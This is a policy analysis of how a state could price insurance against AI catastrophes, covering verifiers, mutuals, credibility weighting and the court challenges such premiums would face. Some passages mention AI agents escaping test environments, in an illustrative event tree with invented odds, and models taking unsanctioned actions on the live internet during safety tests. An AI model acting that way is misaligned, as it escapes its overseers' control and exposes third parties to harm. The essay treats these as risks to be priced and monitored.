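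Weil's main precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which certifies the safety of electrical goods. Supporters of independent verification organizations (IVOs) often cite it because manufacturers pay for its tests. But it began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who lost money when faulty wiring burned buildings down. Weil argues that manufacturers can safely pay today because the people a faulty product would hurt are usually their customers, who therefore demand honest tests. But a cyberattack by an AI system might hurt a company that had never used the system.

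But the developer would still choose its insurer, and an insurer that underprices a rare disaster can profit for years. Trout describes a similar temptation with harms that take decades to appear, such as asbestos disease, because an underwriter can sell cheap cover today and leave the claims to a successor.

Weil concedes that for the most extreme losses, which would bankrupt an insurer, the insurer has no better incentive than a paid auditor to estimate the risk accurately. Policy limits weaken that incentive for much smaller losses too. Suppose a developer has $2 billion of private cover below the $100 billion example layer, and the insurer puts the yearly chance of a disaster that would exhaust both at 0.1% when it is really 1%. The insurer would underestimate its own yearly claims by $18 million, while a state that used the same probability would undercharge for the $100 billion layer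 by $900 million a year.

For these risks, Weil would require insurers to disclose their assessments and hold them liable for false ones, with some public oversight. Those duties would help, but officials would again need to be able to recognise a bad assessment. Weil adds that the precautions that prevent insurable losses, such as better containment, mostly reduce the extreme risks too. As with schedule rating, that depends on how far small and large disasters share causes.

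### The case for competing verifiers

Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the IVO model, takes no donations from corporations. It argues that AI changes too quickly for any fixed set of rules. In a statement, it welcomed the FRONTIER Act because competing verifiers could keep improving their methods, and the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work failed "in the field". Fathom also wants officials to have more power to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent.

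This is a good argument for letting several firms design tests, but not for letting developers choose among those firms. An agency could license five IVOs and assign them to developers itself. The IVOs would then compete for a good record in back-checks instead of for developers' approval.

The bill's protection from lawsuits is hard to reconcile with Fathom's promise that verifiers will be accountable for real-world outcomes, but there is a practical reason for it. A small research firm could never pay for a $100 billion disaster, and the threat of being sued for one might drive away careful firms while barely worrying those with nothing to lose.

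### A mutual owned by the developers

The developers could also insure one another through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, an article written with Trout and Rune Kvist, argues that a mutual would enforce safety standards, review members' incidents and pool safety research, because the companies' own money would be at stake. (Dattani and Kvist work for the same AI underwriting firm as Trout.)

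Trout (2025) argues for mutuals, noting that they account for nearly all the best-known examples of insurers improving safety. Members understand the technology, can put pressure on a careless colleague, and keep the benefits of any safety research they fund. Nuclear operators lend engineers to their industry's safety bodies, and AI developers could do the same. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) cites large American law firms, many of which insure one another through mutuals even though they compete for clients. According to the article, AI developers would likely have a similar motive if the law made them share the cost of one another's disasters.

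Trout would require each leading developer to carry at least about $2 billion of catastrophe cover. Developers could not use a captive that insures only its parent company, because such an insurer would do little to correct the parent's overconfidence or its urge to race ahead. If they failed to form a mutual, the government could force ordinary insurers to create a joint pool, which would probably charge more.

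The closest precedent for an AI catastrophe mutual is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual owned by power companies. But it mainly pays its members for damage to their own plants and for lost output. An AI mutual would mostly pay people who aren't members, so its members could also save money by disputing claims.

Trout warns that a single mutual insurer covering every developer can reduce its members' liability by keeping the industry's normal practice undemanding, because courts in negligence cases often compare a company's conduct with that practice. The insurer also has little reason to fund research that would show its members should all take more care. He therefore prefers strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was.

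The members might also pressure the mutual to undercharge them. Trout proposes requiring the mutual to hold a high financial-strength rating from an agency such as AM Best. This would help, but insurers pay AM Best to rate them, so the agency would have a similar conflict of interest.

A mutual's scores would be even less reliable for pricing the state's layer, because every member would gain if the mutual scored them all leniently and left the taxpayer to cover the difference. The state could prevent this by fixing the industry's total bill at $4.41 billion and letting the mutual divide it. One member's discount would then raise the others' premiums, so they would have a reason to challenge it. But three of five members could still vote themselves a 10% discount, worth $88 million each, by charging the other two an extra $132 million each, and it would be even easier to overcharge a new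 competitor.

Such cooperation also raises antitrust concerns. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout objects that AI companies want immunity from laws against collusion. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, replies that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Sharing incident reports is easier to defend than refusing to insure a rival, because the refusal could shut the rival down if the law required it to have cover.

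A mutual could not replace the state either. Trout and colleagues want the mutual to draw on the expertise of ordinary insurers and reinsurers, but don't expect them to supply most of the capital. They suggest the government could share summary results from its classified tests of frontier models. That would give the mutual evidence its members could not influence.

### Assessors inside the laboratories

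Developers have started to give some outsiders internal access voluntarily. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, would have access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. It cannot veto the METR staff's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

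In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four research organizations (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These assessors may see much more than an ordinary auditor, but they are less independent than bank examiners. A bank cannot choose its examiners or decide what they may examine. Even an assessor that takes no money from a developer depends on it for access, and the developer can decline to renew a voluntary agreement after an embarrassing report.

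Redactions and delays matter more when a premium depends on the findings. If a report would add $400 million to a developer's yearly premium, a three-month delay saves the company $100 million. A redaction could hide the one test result that justified the increase. An agency should therefore receive the full report on the same day as the developer, as under the FRONTIER Act, even if the public later sees less of it.

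According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), a law signed in July makes Illinois the first state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. But Congress could stop the audits before they begin by passing the FRONTIER Act, which would ban similar state rules. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists the Illinois law among those the ban is meant to cover.

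### Comparing the designs

| Design | Who chooses the verifier | Who pays | What leniency could cost the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary private audit | Developer | Developer | Its reputation |
| FRONTIER Act | Developer, from licensed firms | Presumably the developer | Its licence |
| Mandatory insurance | Developer, by choosing an insurer | Insurer, out of the premium | Claims up to the policy limit |
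| Industry mutual | All the developers together | All the developers together | Claims, shared among the members |
| Gujarat system | Public agency, by lot | Central fund | Part of its fee, if a back-check finds errors |

Insurers and mutuals have the strongest incentive to verify safety when they can pay the losses themselves, so they are good candidates to do it for losses below $10 billion. For the state's layer, the Gujarat system is better, because the verifier gains nothing by pleasing the developer and can lose money long before a catastrophe. It would also be cheap. If a full assessment costs $20 million, assessing five developers and repeating a fifth of the work would cost $120 million a year, less than 3% of the $4.41 billion in premiums.

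Random assignment is harder with so few companies. If only three firms are qualified as verifiers, each can expect to work with every developer again, perhaps as a consultant. The agency would have to ban verifiers from doing other work for developers and keep each team in place long enough to learn how a developer operates.

Industries also resist losing the ability to choose their evaluators. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a public board that would assign rating agencies to new structured securities, but the final law required a study instead, and regulators never created the board.

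Paying verifiers centrally also gives the agency power over them, and choosing them by lot is no protection if the agency has filled the pool with lenient firms. A body outside the agency should therefore carry out the back-checks and publish how often they confirm each verifier's results.

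## Combining several estimates into one premium

A state could run an expert panel, assign auditors at random and let traders bet on catastrophe contracts at the same time. It would then have several estimates for each developer but would have to charge a single premium. Averaging the estimates would be a mistake, because the panel, the auditors and the traders answer different questions.

A panel or an actuarial agency can estimate how much risk the whole industry creates. Auditors can tell which of two developers has better containment, but they can't tell from an audit whether a typical developer's yearly risk is 0.1% or 1%. A market price is a poor guide to the level of risk because interest rates and the appeal of long shots distort it. But those distortions usually change slowly, so if a price doubles in a week, traders may have learned something, even if the price was wrong both before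 and after.

The state could use each source for what it does best with this formula:

premium = layer × industry probability × developer's share × (1 + audit adjustment).

The premium combines the panel's probability, the developer's share of the exposure base, and a capped credit or debit from the auditors. If five developers average 0.882%, the industry owes $4.41 billion for the example layer. A developer with a quarter of the exposure and a 10% debit would pay $1.21 billion. The agency uses the market price only to decide when to review the premium, not to calculate it.

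Existing proposals also combine several sources. The bonds described in AI Frontiers would combine investors' prices with an index of safety practices. Trout and colleagues would use incident data and evaluation scores for ordinary losses, then add a mutual insurer, catastrophe bonds and a government backstop for the largest losses. Neither proposal has a rule for what to do when its sources conflict.

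### Sources that share an input

Agreement between estimates is weaker confirmation when they rely on the same evidence. Suppose the panel, a bond modeller and an auditor all put a developer's risk at 1%. All three may have relied on the same government test of the developer's model, in which case they would all have missed any flaw that the test missed.

Suppose three reports all rely on the same test result, which favours high risk over low risk by 3 to 1. An agency that started with even odds should now put the probability of high risk at 75%. If it treated the reports as independent, it would multiply the three ratios, get odds of 27 to 1, and put the probability at 96%.

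Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, show that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, m sources are equally accurate and every pair of errors has the correlation ρ. They are then worth

m ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent sources. With a correlation of 0.8, three sources are worth 1.15, and even a thousand are worth only 1.25. An agency would gain more from one estimator who used different tests than from ten more who used the same ones. It should make every source list the tests, incident reports and scenarios behind its number, and keep at least one team from seeing the others' estimates until it has finished its own.

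### Credibility weighting

Actuaries often have to price a customer whose own record is short. They start with an estimate for similar customers and move it towards the customer's record as that record grows:

new estimate = Z × observed rate + (1 − Z) × prior estimate, where Z = n/(n + k).

Here n is the number of years observed, and k is the number of years at which the record gets the same weight as the prior estimate. To find k, the actuary divides the variance that chance alone causes in one year's results by the variance of the plausible true rates. The more uncertain the prior estimate, the smaller k is, and the sooner the record outweighs that estimate.

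When applied to catastrophes themselves, the rule lowers the premium only slowly if none occur. The five experts' estimates give a k of about 69 years, so one year without a catastrophe would lower the $882 million premium to $869 million, and ten would lower it to $771 million. A catastrophe in the first year would raise it to $2.29 billion.

Near misses happen more often. A near miss is an event that could have led to a catastrophe but didn't, such as an agent escaping from its test environment. Suppose the panel expects four a year from a typical developer, and thinks that developers' true rates vary around this figure with a variance of two. If near misses arrive at random, the chance variance of a year's count equals its average, so k is 4/2, or two years. A developer that has ten near misses in its first year gets a Z of 1/3 and an estimated rate of

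1/3 × 10 + 2/3 × 4 = 6 a year.

If four near misses a year go with a catastrophe risk of 0.882%, six imply 1.32%, and the premium rises to $1.32 billion.

The last step is the weak one, because it assumes that every near miss comes equally close to disaster. Staff at America's nuclear regulator, the NRC, instead use a model of each plant to calculate the probability that an event would have led to reactor core damage, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*. They call an equipment fault a precursor if it raised that probability by at least one in a million. Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, reports that plants filed 165 event reports in 2024. The staff analysed 24 of them in detail and identified ten precursors for the year, including one from an inspection.

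In the decade to 2024, the NRC found 74 precursors, and two of them carried about 65% of the total risk. On average, each of those two was about 67 times as dangerous as each of the others, so an insurer that only counted precursors, without weighing how dangerous each one was, would have missed most of the risk.

The nuclear calculation uses event trees, which Jackson and colleagues describe as starting from an initiating event and branching at each safety system that might work or fail. For an escaped AI agent, the tree might have a 1 in 20 chance of reaching a critical system, a 1 in 5 chance that nobody stops it in time, and a 1 in 50 chance that the damage then passes $10 billion. Multiplied together, these come to 1 in 5,000, or 0.02%. Attackers who copied the weights of a powerful unreleased model might score 2%. (All these figures are invented.)

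If one developer had ten escapes and another had nine escapes and a theft, both would have ten near misses, but their modelled probabilities would add up to 0.2% and 2.18%. With a Z of 1/3, their premiums would be $655 million and $1.31 billion. In practice k should be larger, because one severe event can change the total a lot. If k were ten years, the premiums would be $820 million and $1.00 billion.

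The branches still need probabilities. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls the evidence on how well safety controls work "severely limited" and warns that past incidents will not necessarily resemble future ones. The probabilities would therefore come from experts, quite possibly the panel that produced the prior estimate, in which case the "observed" rate would partly repeat that panel's opinion. Fault tree analysis of AI incidents is also new. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes an attempt to build fault trees by having language models infer causes from incident reports, and says that looking for patterns across incidents requires a common taxonomy and reporting system.

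Some catastrophes might also happen without any near misses. If half of the panel's 0.882% comes from the risk of a customer secretly designing a pathogen, a year without escapes is little evidence about that half, and the agency should apply the credibility formula only to the other half.

Old evidence also becomes less relevant. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of task agents can complete doubles roughly every four months, so last year's near misses came from much weaker systems. If the agency halves the weight of its evidence every six months, even an endless record counts for at most about 0.72 years of new evidence. With a k of two years, Z then never rises above 27%, and the panel's estimate always gets most of the weight.

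The rule also penalizes honest reporting. In the first example, each extra near miss that a developer reports adds about $74 million to its premium. The agency could use voluntary reports only to adjust the industry's total, so that a developer with a fifth of the exposure would bear a fifth of the increase. It could base individual premiums on near misses that the law requires developers to report or that auditors find themselves.

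### A corridor around the panel's estimate

Under a corridor rule, the panel's estimate sets the premium and the market price can only trigger a review. Suppose the corridor runs from half the panel's figure to double it, or from 0.44 to 1.76 cents on a $1 contract. If the 60-day average price leaves the corridor, the agency has 60 days to re-examine the developer. The premium stays the same unless the review finds a reason to change it.

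Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales proposed a similar rule for large banks after the 2008 crisis, which Hart explains in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *A New Capital Regulation For Large Financial Institutions* (2009). The rule uses the price of credit default swaps, which pay out if a bank fails to repay its debts. When that price passes a threshold, the bank must issue shares until the price falls back. If the price stays high, the regulator carries out a stress test. If it then concludes that the market was wrong, it must put government money into the bank to show that it believes its own conclusion. An AI agency that overruled the market would have nothing comparable at stake, so the law should at least make it publish its reasons.

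The corridor removes the reward for most manipulation. Pushing the price from 1 cent to 0.5 cents would no longer save a developer $500 million a year, because both prices are inside the corridor.

Near the price that triggers a review, however, a developer can gain more by holding the price down than it would if the price set the premium directly. Suppose bad news would take the price to 2 cents, the next scheduled panel is six months away, and a review would have an even chance of raising the premium to $2 billion. By holding the price just below the 1.76-cent trigger, the developer avoids an expected $280 million. With a direct link, the same push would save only $120 million over the six months. One fix is to backdate any increase to the event that caused it, such as the release of a new model, so that delay saves the developer little more than interest.

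The corridor is also slow to trigger a review. If the price jumped from 0.88 to 2 cents and stayed there, the 60-day average would take 47 days to cross the corridor's edge. By the end of the 60-day review that followed, the state would have undercharged by about $330 million, though backdating could recover it. A rise in the true risk to 1.7% would never start a review and would cost the state $818 million a year until the next panel. A narrower corridor would catch that rise but cause more false alarms.

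Another problem arises if a review makes the developer safer. *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) shows that prices can become less informative when officials act on them, because traders anticipate the action. Suppose a flaw raises a developer's risk to 3%, and a review would force a repair that cuts it to 0.8%. If traders expect the review, they price the contract near 0.8 cents, which is inside the corridor, so no review takes place. If they don't expect a review, the price rises to 3 cents, and officials start one.

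In their model, an official can learn from the price only if the official's own information is precise. So a market can't replace inspectors, and it is most useful to an agency that already has good ones. They also suggest a second contract that pays if the official acts. If the catastrophe contract traded at 0.8 cents and the second contract implied a 90% chance of a forced repair, the agency could see that the catastrophe price may be low because traders expect the repair.

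*Government intervention and information aggregation* (2014) finds that when a government discloses its own information about the underlying facts, it weakens traders' incentives and makes the price less informative, while disclosing its policy goal has the opposite effect. The agency should therefore publish the corridor rule in full. Publishing the panel's estimate beside the market would help traders resist manipulation but give them less reason to do research. The agency can hardly hide the estimate anyway, since anyone who knows the premium formula can calculate it from the bill.

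### When to reprice

Suppose a developer's risk starts the year at 0.882% and doubles by year-end. A premium fixed in January would leave the state about $390 million short over the year. Quarterly repricing would cut the shortfall to $107 million. But experts cannot run a full elicitation every three months, so a sensible compromise is a yearly panel, quarterly updates based on near misses and test results, and extra reviews after certain events.

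An agency could borrow the timetable in the Great American AI Act, an early federal draft from June 2026. According to CSIS, a licensed verifier would assess each large developer every six months, and officials could order extra audits after a critical safety incident or a major model change. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes an early warning system, based on banking rules, for models that laboratories use internally. A government clearinghouse would collect reports on dangerous capabilities, signs of autonomy and security breaches, and the responses would be fixed in advance. Fixed responses matter for premiums because an agency that decides after each incident whether to reprice gives the developer a chance to talk it out of repricing.

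| Event | Who reports it | What the agency reconsiders |
|---|---|---|
| A model passes a stated capability threshold | Developer or government testers | That developer's premium, and the industry's if rivals are close behind |
| Someone steals model weights | Developer, under a legal deadline | That developer's premium |
| A near miss has a modelled catastrophe risk above 0.1% | Developer or auditor | That developer's premium |
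| Tests show that a common safeguard fails | Any verifier | The industry's total |
| The market price leaves the corridor | Exchange | Whether the panel has missed something |

The thresholds can't be too low. CSIS reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found OpenAI and Anthropic models taking unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs, and says such incidents now happen monthly. If every incident forced a full repricing, the agency would never finish one before the next began. Developers could split a major upgrade into many minor ones to avoid triggering a review, so the capability trigger should be based on the total change since the last review.

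### A tenfold disagreement

Suppose the agency's catastrophe model puts a developer's yearly risk at 0.1%, while the panel puts it at 1%. The premium would be either $100 million or $1 billion. Before choosing, the agency should compare the two event trees branch by branch. They may differ only in the chance that a safeguard fails, which the agency puts at 1 in 100 and the panel at 1 in 10. A few weeks of red teaming might resolve that difference.

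If the disagreement concerns something nobody can test, someone has to decide. A small board whose members serve fixed terms could hear both sides and explain its choice in writing. The agency and the panel shouldn't decide, since each would be judging its own work, and neither should a minister who wants the industry to grow.

The law also needs a default in case the board stalls. It would be better to charge the average, $550 million here, after 90 days and settle the difference once the board decides than to keep the old premium. Keeping it would give whoever benefits from it a reason to prolong the dispute. The average can be gamed too, since a panel that raised its figure from 1% to 3% would lift the default premium to $1.55 billion.

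### Two designs for a federal backstop

*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes three tiers of insurance. Developers would have to buy private liability cover, an industry pool would absorb recurring losses that fall short of catastrophe, and the federal government would reinsure extreme losses. CSIS's September 2026 proposal is also layered, but it would start with an incident database and add the federal backstop later. Its rough figures, taken from Trout and colleagues, are about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. With a $20 billion pool, the government would start paying when losses exceeded about $20.5 billion, roughly twice the threshold in the example layer.

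The two pools would suit different rules. Stetler's pool would pay claims regularly, so credibility weighting would soon work well for its ordinary losses. The pool in the CSIS plan follows the nuclear model, in which companies pay their shares after an accident. It would need a rule for dividing the bill but no probability estimate in advance. However, a developer bankrupted by the disaster couldn't pay its share. For the federal tier, Stetler relies on "adaptive eligibility criteria". Those could use the same triggers as repricing, though losing eligibility is a much blunter penalty than paying 20% more.

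The CSIS database would have two tracks. Companies would report routine incidents voluntarily and anonymously in return for some legal protection, as pilots do with aviation near misses. Reporting would be mandatory for severe incidents in health care and critical infrastructure. Anonymous reports could help set the industry's total but not an individual developer's premium, so an agency would need the mandatory track to cover frontier developers too.

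CSIS also wants the law to define in advance which failures count as an AI catastrophe, how large the losses must be and who certifies them. It cites as a warning the dispute between the drug company Merck and its insurers over about $1.4 billion of losses from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, which they settled only in January 2024. Everyone who estimates the risk should use the same definition. If the backstop pays only for certified failures of a model, but the panel estimates all AI losses above $10 billion, the premium will include disasters that the state never pays for.

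A backstop with a 0.1% yearly chance of paying $100 billion has an expected cost of $100 million a year, even in years when it pays nothing. Advocates of waiting are therefore wrong, as a matter of pricing, to say that it would cost nothing if it never paid out. They also say that a backstop without loss data would be "authorized in the dark", which is only partly right. A database of invented medical codes and fraudulent invoices would help insurers price ordinary claims, but it could grow for decades without showing how often a $100 billion loss occurs.

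*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) argues that a federal backstop has the greatest capacity for extreme losses but the weakest near-term political prospects, because no large AI loss has yet pushed lawmakers to act. Congress might therefore act only after a disaster. By then, the credibility formula would multiply the panel's estimate by 2.6 after a single event, and developers would be lobbying over the value of k. Congress could set the formula, the corridor and the tie-breaking board now and decide the size of the backstop later.

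## What courts would require of a premium set by an agency

Suppose Congress creates the indemnity, and an agency bills a developer $882 million a year by multiplying the panel's average estimate, 0.882%, by the $100 billion example layer. If a court made the agency use the panel's median instead, the annual bill would fall to $300 million, so the developer would have good reason to bring a $20 million lawsuit even with a 4% chance of success.

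### Fee or tax

The developer could first argue that the premium is a tax and that only Congress can set a tax. Courts let Congress leave decisions to an agency if Congress supplies an "intelligible principle", meaning a general policy and limits that a judge can check.

Pipeline companies tried this argument in the 1980s, after Congress told the Secretary of Transportation to recover the cost of safety programs from them. The Secretary charged $6.41 per mile for pipelines that carry hazardous liquids, and the Mid-America Pipeline Company received a bill for $53,023.52, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's brief. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the charge in *Skinner v. Mid-America Pipeline Co.* (1989) and said that the usual test applied whether it was a fee or a tax. Congress had specified who would pay and what the money was for, and had capped the total at 105% of the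 programs' budget.

An AI premium would have no yearly budget to serve as a cap, so a newer case is more useful to the agency. Phone companies must pay into a fund that subsidizes service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Congress set no rate, but told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to collect a "sufficient" amount. In early 2022, that came to 25.2% of the companies' projected revenue. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2025) upheld this arrangement by six votes to three. The majority read "sufficient" as both a floor and a ceiling, so the FCC must collect enough to fund the program but no more than that.

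The majority also pointed to deposit insurance, where Congress lets the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) set banks' charges without a fixed rate. The dissenters wanted a rate or a cap for taxes, but even they classed the FDIC's charges as fees, partly because the program is an insurance plan. An AI indemnity is also insurance, so a premium for it might survive under the dissenters' stricter rule. The Court does not look likely to adopt that rule soon. Law360's *Supreme Court Won't Review HFC Reduction Law* reports that in June 2026 the Court declined to hear a case in which it could have replaced the intelligible-principle test.

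"Sufficient" would be harder to apply to AI, though. The FCC can compare what it collects with what its programs cost, but the AI agency would have to compare its premiums with an expected payout, which the five experts put between $10 million and $3 billion. The Court also expects more guidance from Congress when an agency's decisions affect the whole economy. Congress should therefore define the layer and the losses it covers, and require the premium to equal the expected payout plus any listed loadings.

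The list matters because of the ambiguity loading. Putting a 25% weight on the worst estimate adds about $530 million to the bill. A developer could fairly argue that the resulting bill is more than sufficient to cover an expected payout of $882 million, so the agency would need explicit permission to charge the loading.

### Who may choose the number

The developer would next argue that a private body set its premium. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the biggest coal producers and their miners agree on wages and hours binding on smaller producers. Four years later it upheld a system in which boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) explains that private bodies may help the government only if they work under an agency's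 authority and supervision.

The agency's supervision can be light. A private company owned by an association of carriers forecasts the phone fund's costs, and the challengers complained that the FCC rubber-stamped its figures. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that the forecasts could not take effect without the FCC's approval, "regardless of how freely given". So an expert panel could recommend a premium of 0.882%, and an official could adopt it unchanged every year.

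Auditors' scores are legally riskier if they change a premium automatically. Federal appeals courts disagree about a similar arrangement in horse racing, where a private authority investigates and punishes rule-breakers and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can reverse its sanctions afterwards. The Sixth Circuit allowed this, but the Fifth Circuit found it unconstitutional because penalties take effect at once and the FTC's review comes too late. According to the Congressional Research Service, parties from both cases had asked the Supreme Court to review the rulings, and it had not responded as of early September 2026. An agency setting AI premiums can avoid most of this dispute by requiring an official to approve each audit adjustment before it affects a premium.

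A market price that set the premium directly would have no such approval. The government could reply that laws often tie payments to market rates, such as the yield on Treasury bonds, and nobody thinks this gives bond traders legislative power. But a developer could raise a rival's premium by trading in a thin catastrophe market, whereas no bond trader can cheaply move the Treasury yield. The industry mutual has the same weakness, more obviously. If three members can vote themselves a discount at the expense of the other two, the arrangement closely resembles the coal law that the Court struck down in 1936.

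If the panel were part of the government, rules on appointments would also apply. Anyone who holds a continuing federal post and exercises significant legal authority is an "officer", and officers must normally be appointed by the President or, for lesser posts, a department head. Drawing panelists by lot from an academy's list would not satisfy that rule if the premium they set were binding, but it should be acceptable if they only advise.

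The official who sets the premium will probably also be easy to dismiss. In June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court held that Congress could not protect FTC commissioners from removal by the President. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* says the ruling applies generally to multi-member agencies that exercise executive power. A fixed term would therefore give little protection to that official, or to a board that settles disputes between estimates. Congress could still require the panel to publish its figure first and the official to explain any change in writing. The President could still dismiss the official, but a judge would see that the government had based the premium on 0.1% when the panel's estimate was 0.882%.

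### What "actuarially sound" means

For 40 years, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what a law means. Notice & Comment, a blog on regulation, suggests that this is partly why the Court felt no need to tighten the intelligible-principle test a year later.

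In *Loper Bright*, fishing companies objected when an agency made them pay for the observers who monitored their catch, because Congress had allowed the agency to require observers on boats but had not clearly said who would pay for them. The Supreme Court left that question to lower courts. An AI law that required developers to admit safety auditors but did not say who would pay them would be open to the same objection.

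If Congress asked for an "actuarially sound" premium without defining the phrase, a judge would have to decide whether it allows an ambiguity loading, or even a probability based on expert opinion alone. The American actuarial profession offers limited help, since it warns in its own standards that the phrase has different meanings in different contexts. "Risk-based" is vaguer still, because it could loosely describe either a charge per unit of compute or one that depends on a detailed audit.

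Congress wrote a better standard for bank premiums, defining the FDIC's risk-based system as one that considers the probability that the insurance fund will lose money on a bank, the likely size of the loss, and the fund's need for revenue. Similar wording would make probability times loss the starting point for an AI premium. Congress could also authorize the agency to define the remaining terms by regulation. Under *Loper Bright*, a judge would then check whether the agency had stayed within its authority and reasoned sensibly, rather than decide which definition was best.

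That division of labor may shift again. Law360's *Could A Criminal Sentencing Case Upend Loper Bright?* reports that Justice Neil Gorsuch fears a pending case could leave a "pretty big hole" in the *Loper Bright* rule if the Court tells judges to defer to the US Sentencing Commission's reading of its guidelines. The other justices seemed less worried.

### The evidence for 0.88%

The developer would probably focus on attacking the estimate itself. Its best-known precedent is the Benzene case of 1980. The federal workplace safety agency had cut the limit on benzene, a chemical that causes leukemia, from ten parts per million to one. The agency's evidence came mostly from much higher exposures, and it assumed that no level was safe. The Supreme Court threw out the new limit. Four justices said that the agency first had to find a significant risk at the old limit, and a majority endorsed that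 requirement the following year.

A developer could argue that the AI agency has made the same mistake by extrapolating from small incidents to a $100 billion disaster. But the Benzene rule came from the wording of a workplace safety law, which let OSHA impose costly limits only where they were needed for safety. A premium doesn't need a threshold, because a smaller risk means a smaller premium. The four justices also let OSHA make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. Congress might accidentally bring the threshold back, for instance by requiring cover only from developers that pose a "significant risk". Training compute would be a safer test of who must join.

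The agency's best precedent is *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that permanently buried nuclear waste would leak nothing, although no permanent repository existed. The Supreme Court upheld the assumption without dissent. It said that judges should defer most when an agency makes predictions within its expertise at the frontiers of science. In 2025, in a case about a proposed Utah railway, the Court again told judges to defer substantially to agencies' environmental predictions.

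A judge would probably apply the same attitude to AI, but the comparison is imperfect. The NRC had acknowledged the uncertainty and balanced its optimistic assumption with pessimistic ones elsewhere in the same analysis. It also had years of experience with reactors, while a new AI agency would have no such experience and would have to admit that nobody knows which of its five experts is right.

An agency can act on evidence it admits is uncertain, but it must explain why that evidence led it to one choice over the obvious alternatives. The Supreme Court made this clear later the same month in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*. The government had dropped a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seatbelts in new cars, because it doubted that people would leave the belts fastened. The Court found the decision arbitrary, partly because the agency had never considered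 requiring airbags alone.

For the 0.882% estimate, an unexplained average is therefore a bigger problem than the 300-fold range. The agency must explain why it used the arithmetic mean when the median or the geometric mean would have produced a much lower bill. A judge can follow the reasoning that the mean equals the state's expected payout if any of the five experts may be right. It would not be enough to say that the panel exercised its judgment. The agency should also explain why it weighted the experts equally and how it chose them.

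The agency should also publish the result without the most worried expert, because removing that expert would cut the bill to $353 million. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court blocked an air-pollution plan for 23 states while the lawsuit continued, because the Environmental Protection Agency had not properly explained whether its cost calculations would still hold if some of the states dropped out. A developer's lawyers would ask whether the agency's premium would still hold if some of the experts were removed.

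An agency also risks losing in court if it departs from its published method. MetLife won such a case in 2016 against a council of financial regulators, which had decided that the insurer's collapse could threaten the American financial system. The council had said in its guidance that it would assess how vulnerable a company was to distress, but it assumed MetLife's distress and considered only the consequences. Judge Rosemary Collyer overturned the decision, also faulting the council for not projecting the actual losses and for ignoring what its decision would cost MetLife.

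An AI agency that estimates a probability and a loss has done much of what the council failed to do. It could still lose in court if its manual promised to weight experts by their answers to seed questions and it then used equal weights without saying so. A challenge over cost is easier to avoid. Judge Collyer relied on an earlier ruling that an agency told to regulate where "appropriate" must consider cost, so Congress should not ask for an "appropriate" premium. Her decision does not bind other judges, and no appeals court reviewed it because the government dropped its appeal in 2018.

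### Models, updates and rivals' secrets

A court can strike down even a well-reasoned premium if the developer had no fair chance to challenge the calculation. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) is defending a lawsuit of this kind over Risk Rating 2.0, the system it has used since 2021 to price flood insurance for individual homes. Louisiana, Florida and eight other states sued in 2023, arguing among other things that FEMA did not invite public comment and kept its models secret. The U.S. Department of Justice answered that the states had no right to sue and that FEMA had acted within its powers.

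Judge Darrel Papillion refused to suspend the new flood insurance prices while the case continued, and pointed to problems that an injunction might cause, according to CBS News' *Judge rejects blocking flood insurance changes*. But he let all but one of the claims proceed, as the Louisiana Attorney General's Office's *Statement from Attorney General Liz Murrill on lawsuit challenging FEMA's Risk Rating* notes. It is therefore still undecided whether a federal insurer can price individual customers with models that those customers can't fully inspect. The early ruling suggests that a court would be reluctant to suspend an AI premium if that left the status of a $100 billion cover in doubt.

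An agency that relies on a study must normally let the public see it in time to comment. In 2008 a federal appeals court ruled against the FCC for blacking out passages when it published staff studies it had relied on. An AI agency should expect a similar ruling if it publishes the panel's average and hides the dissenting estimates. It could keep attack scenarios secret for security reasons, but a judge might then insist on reading them privately.

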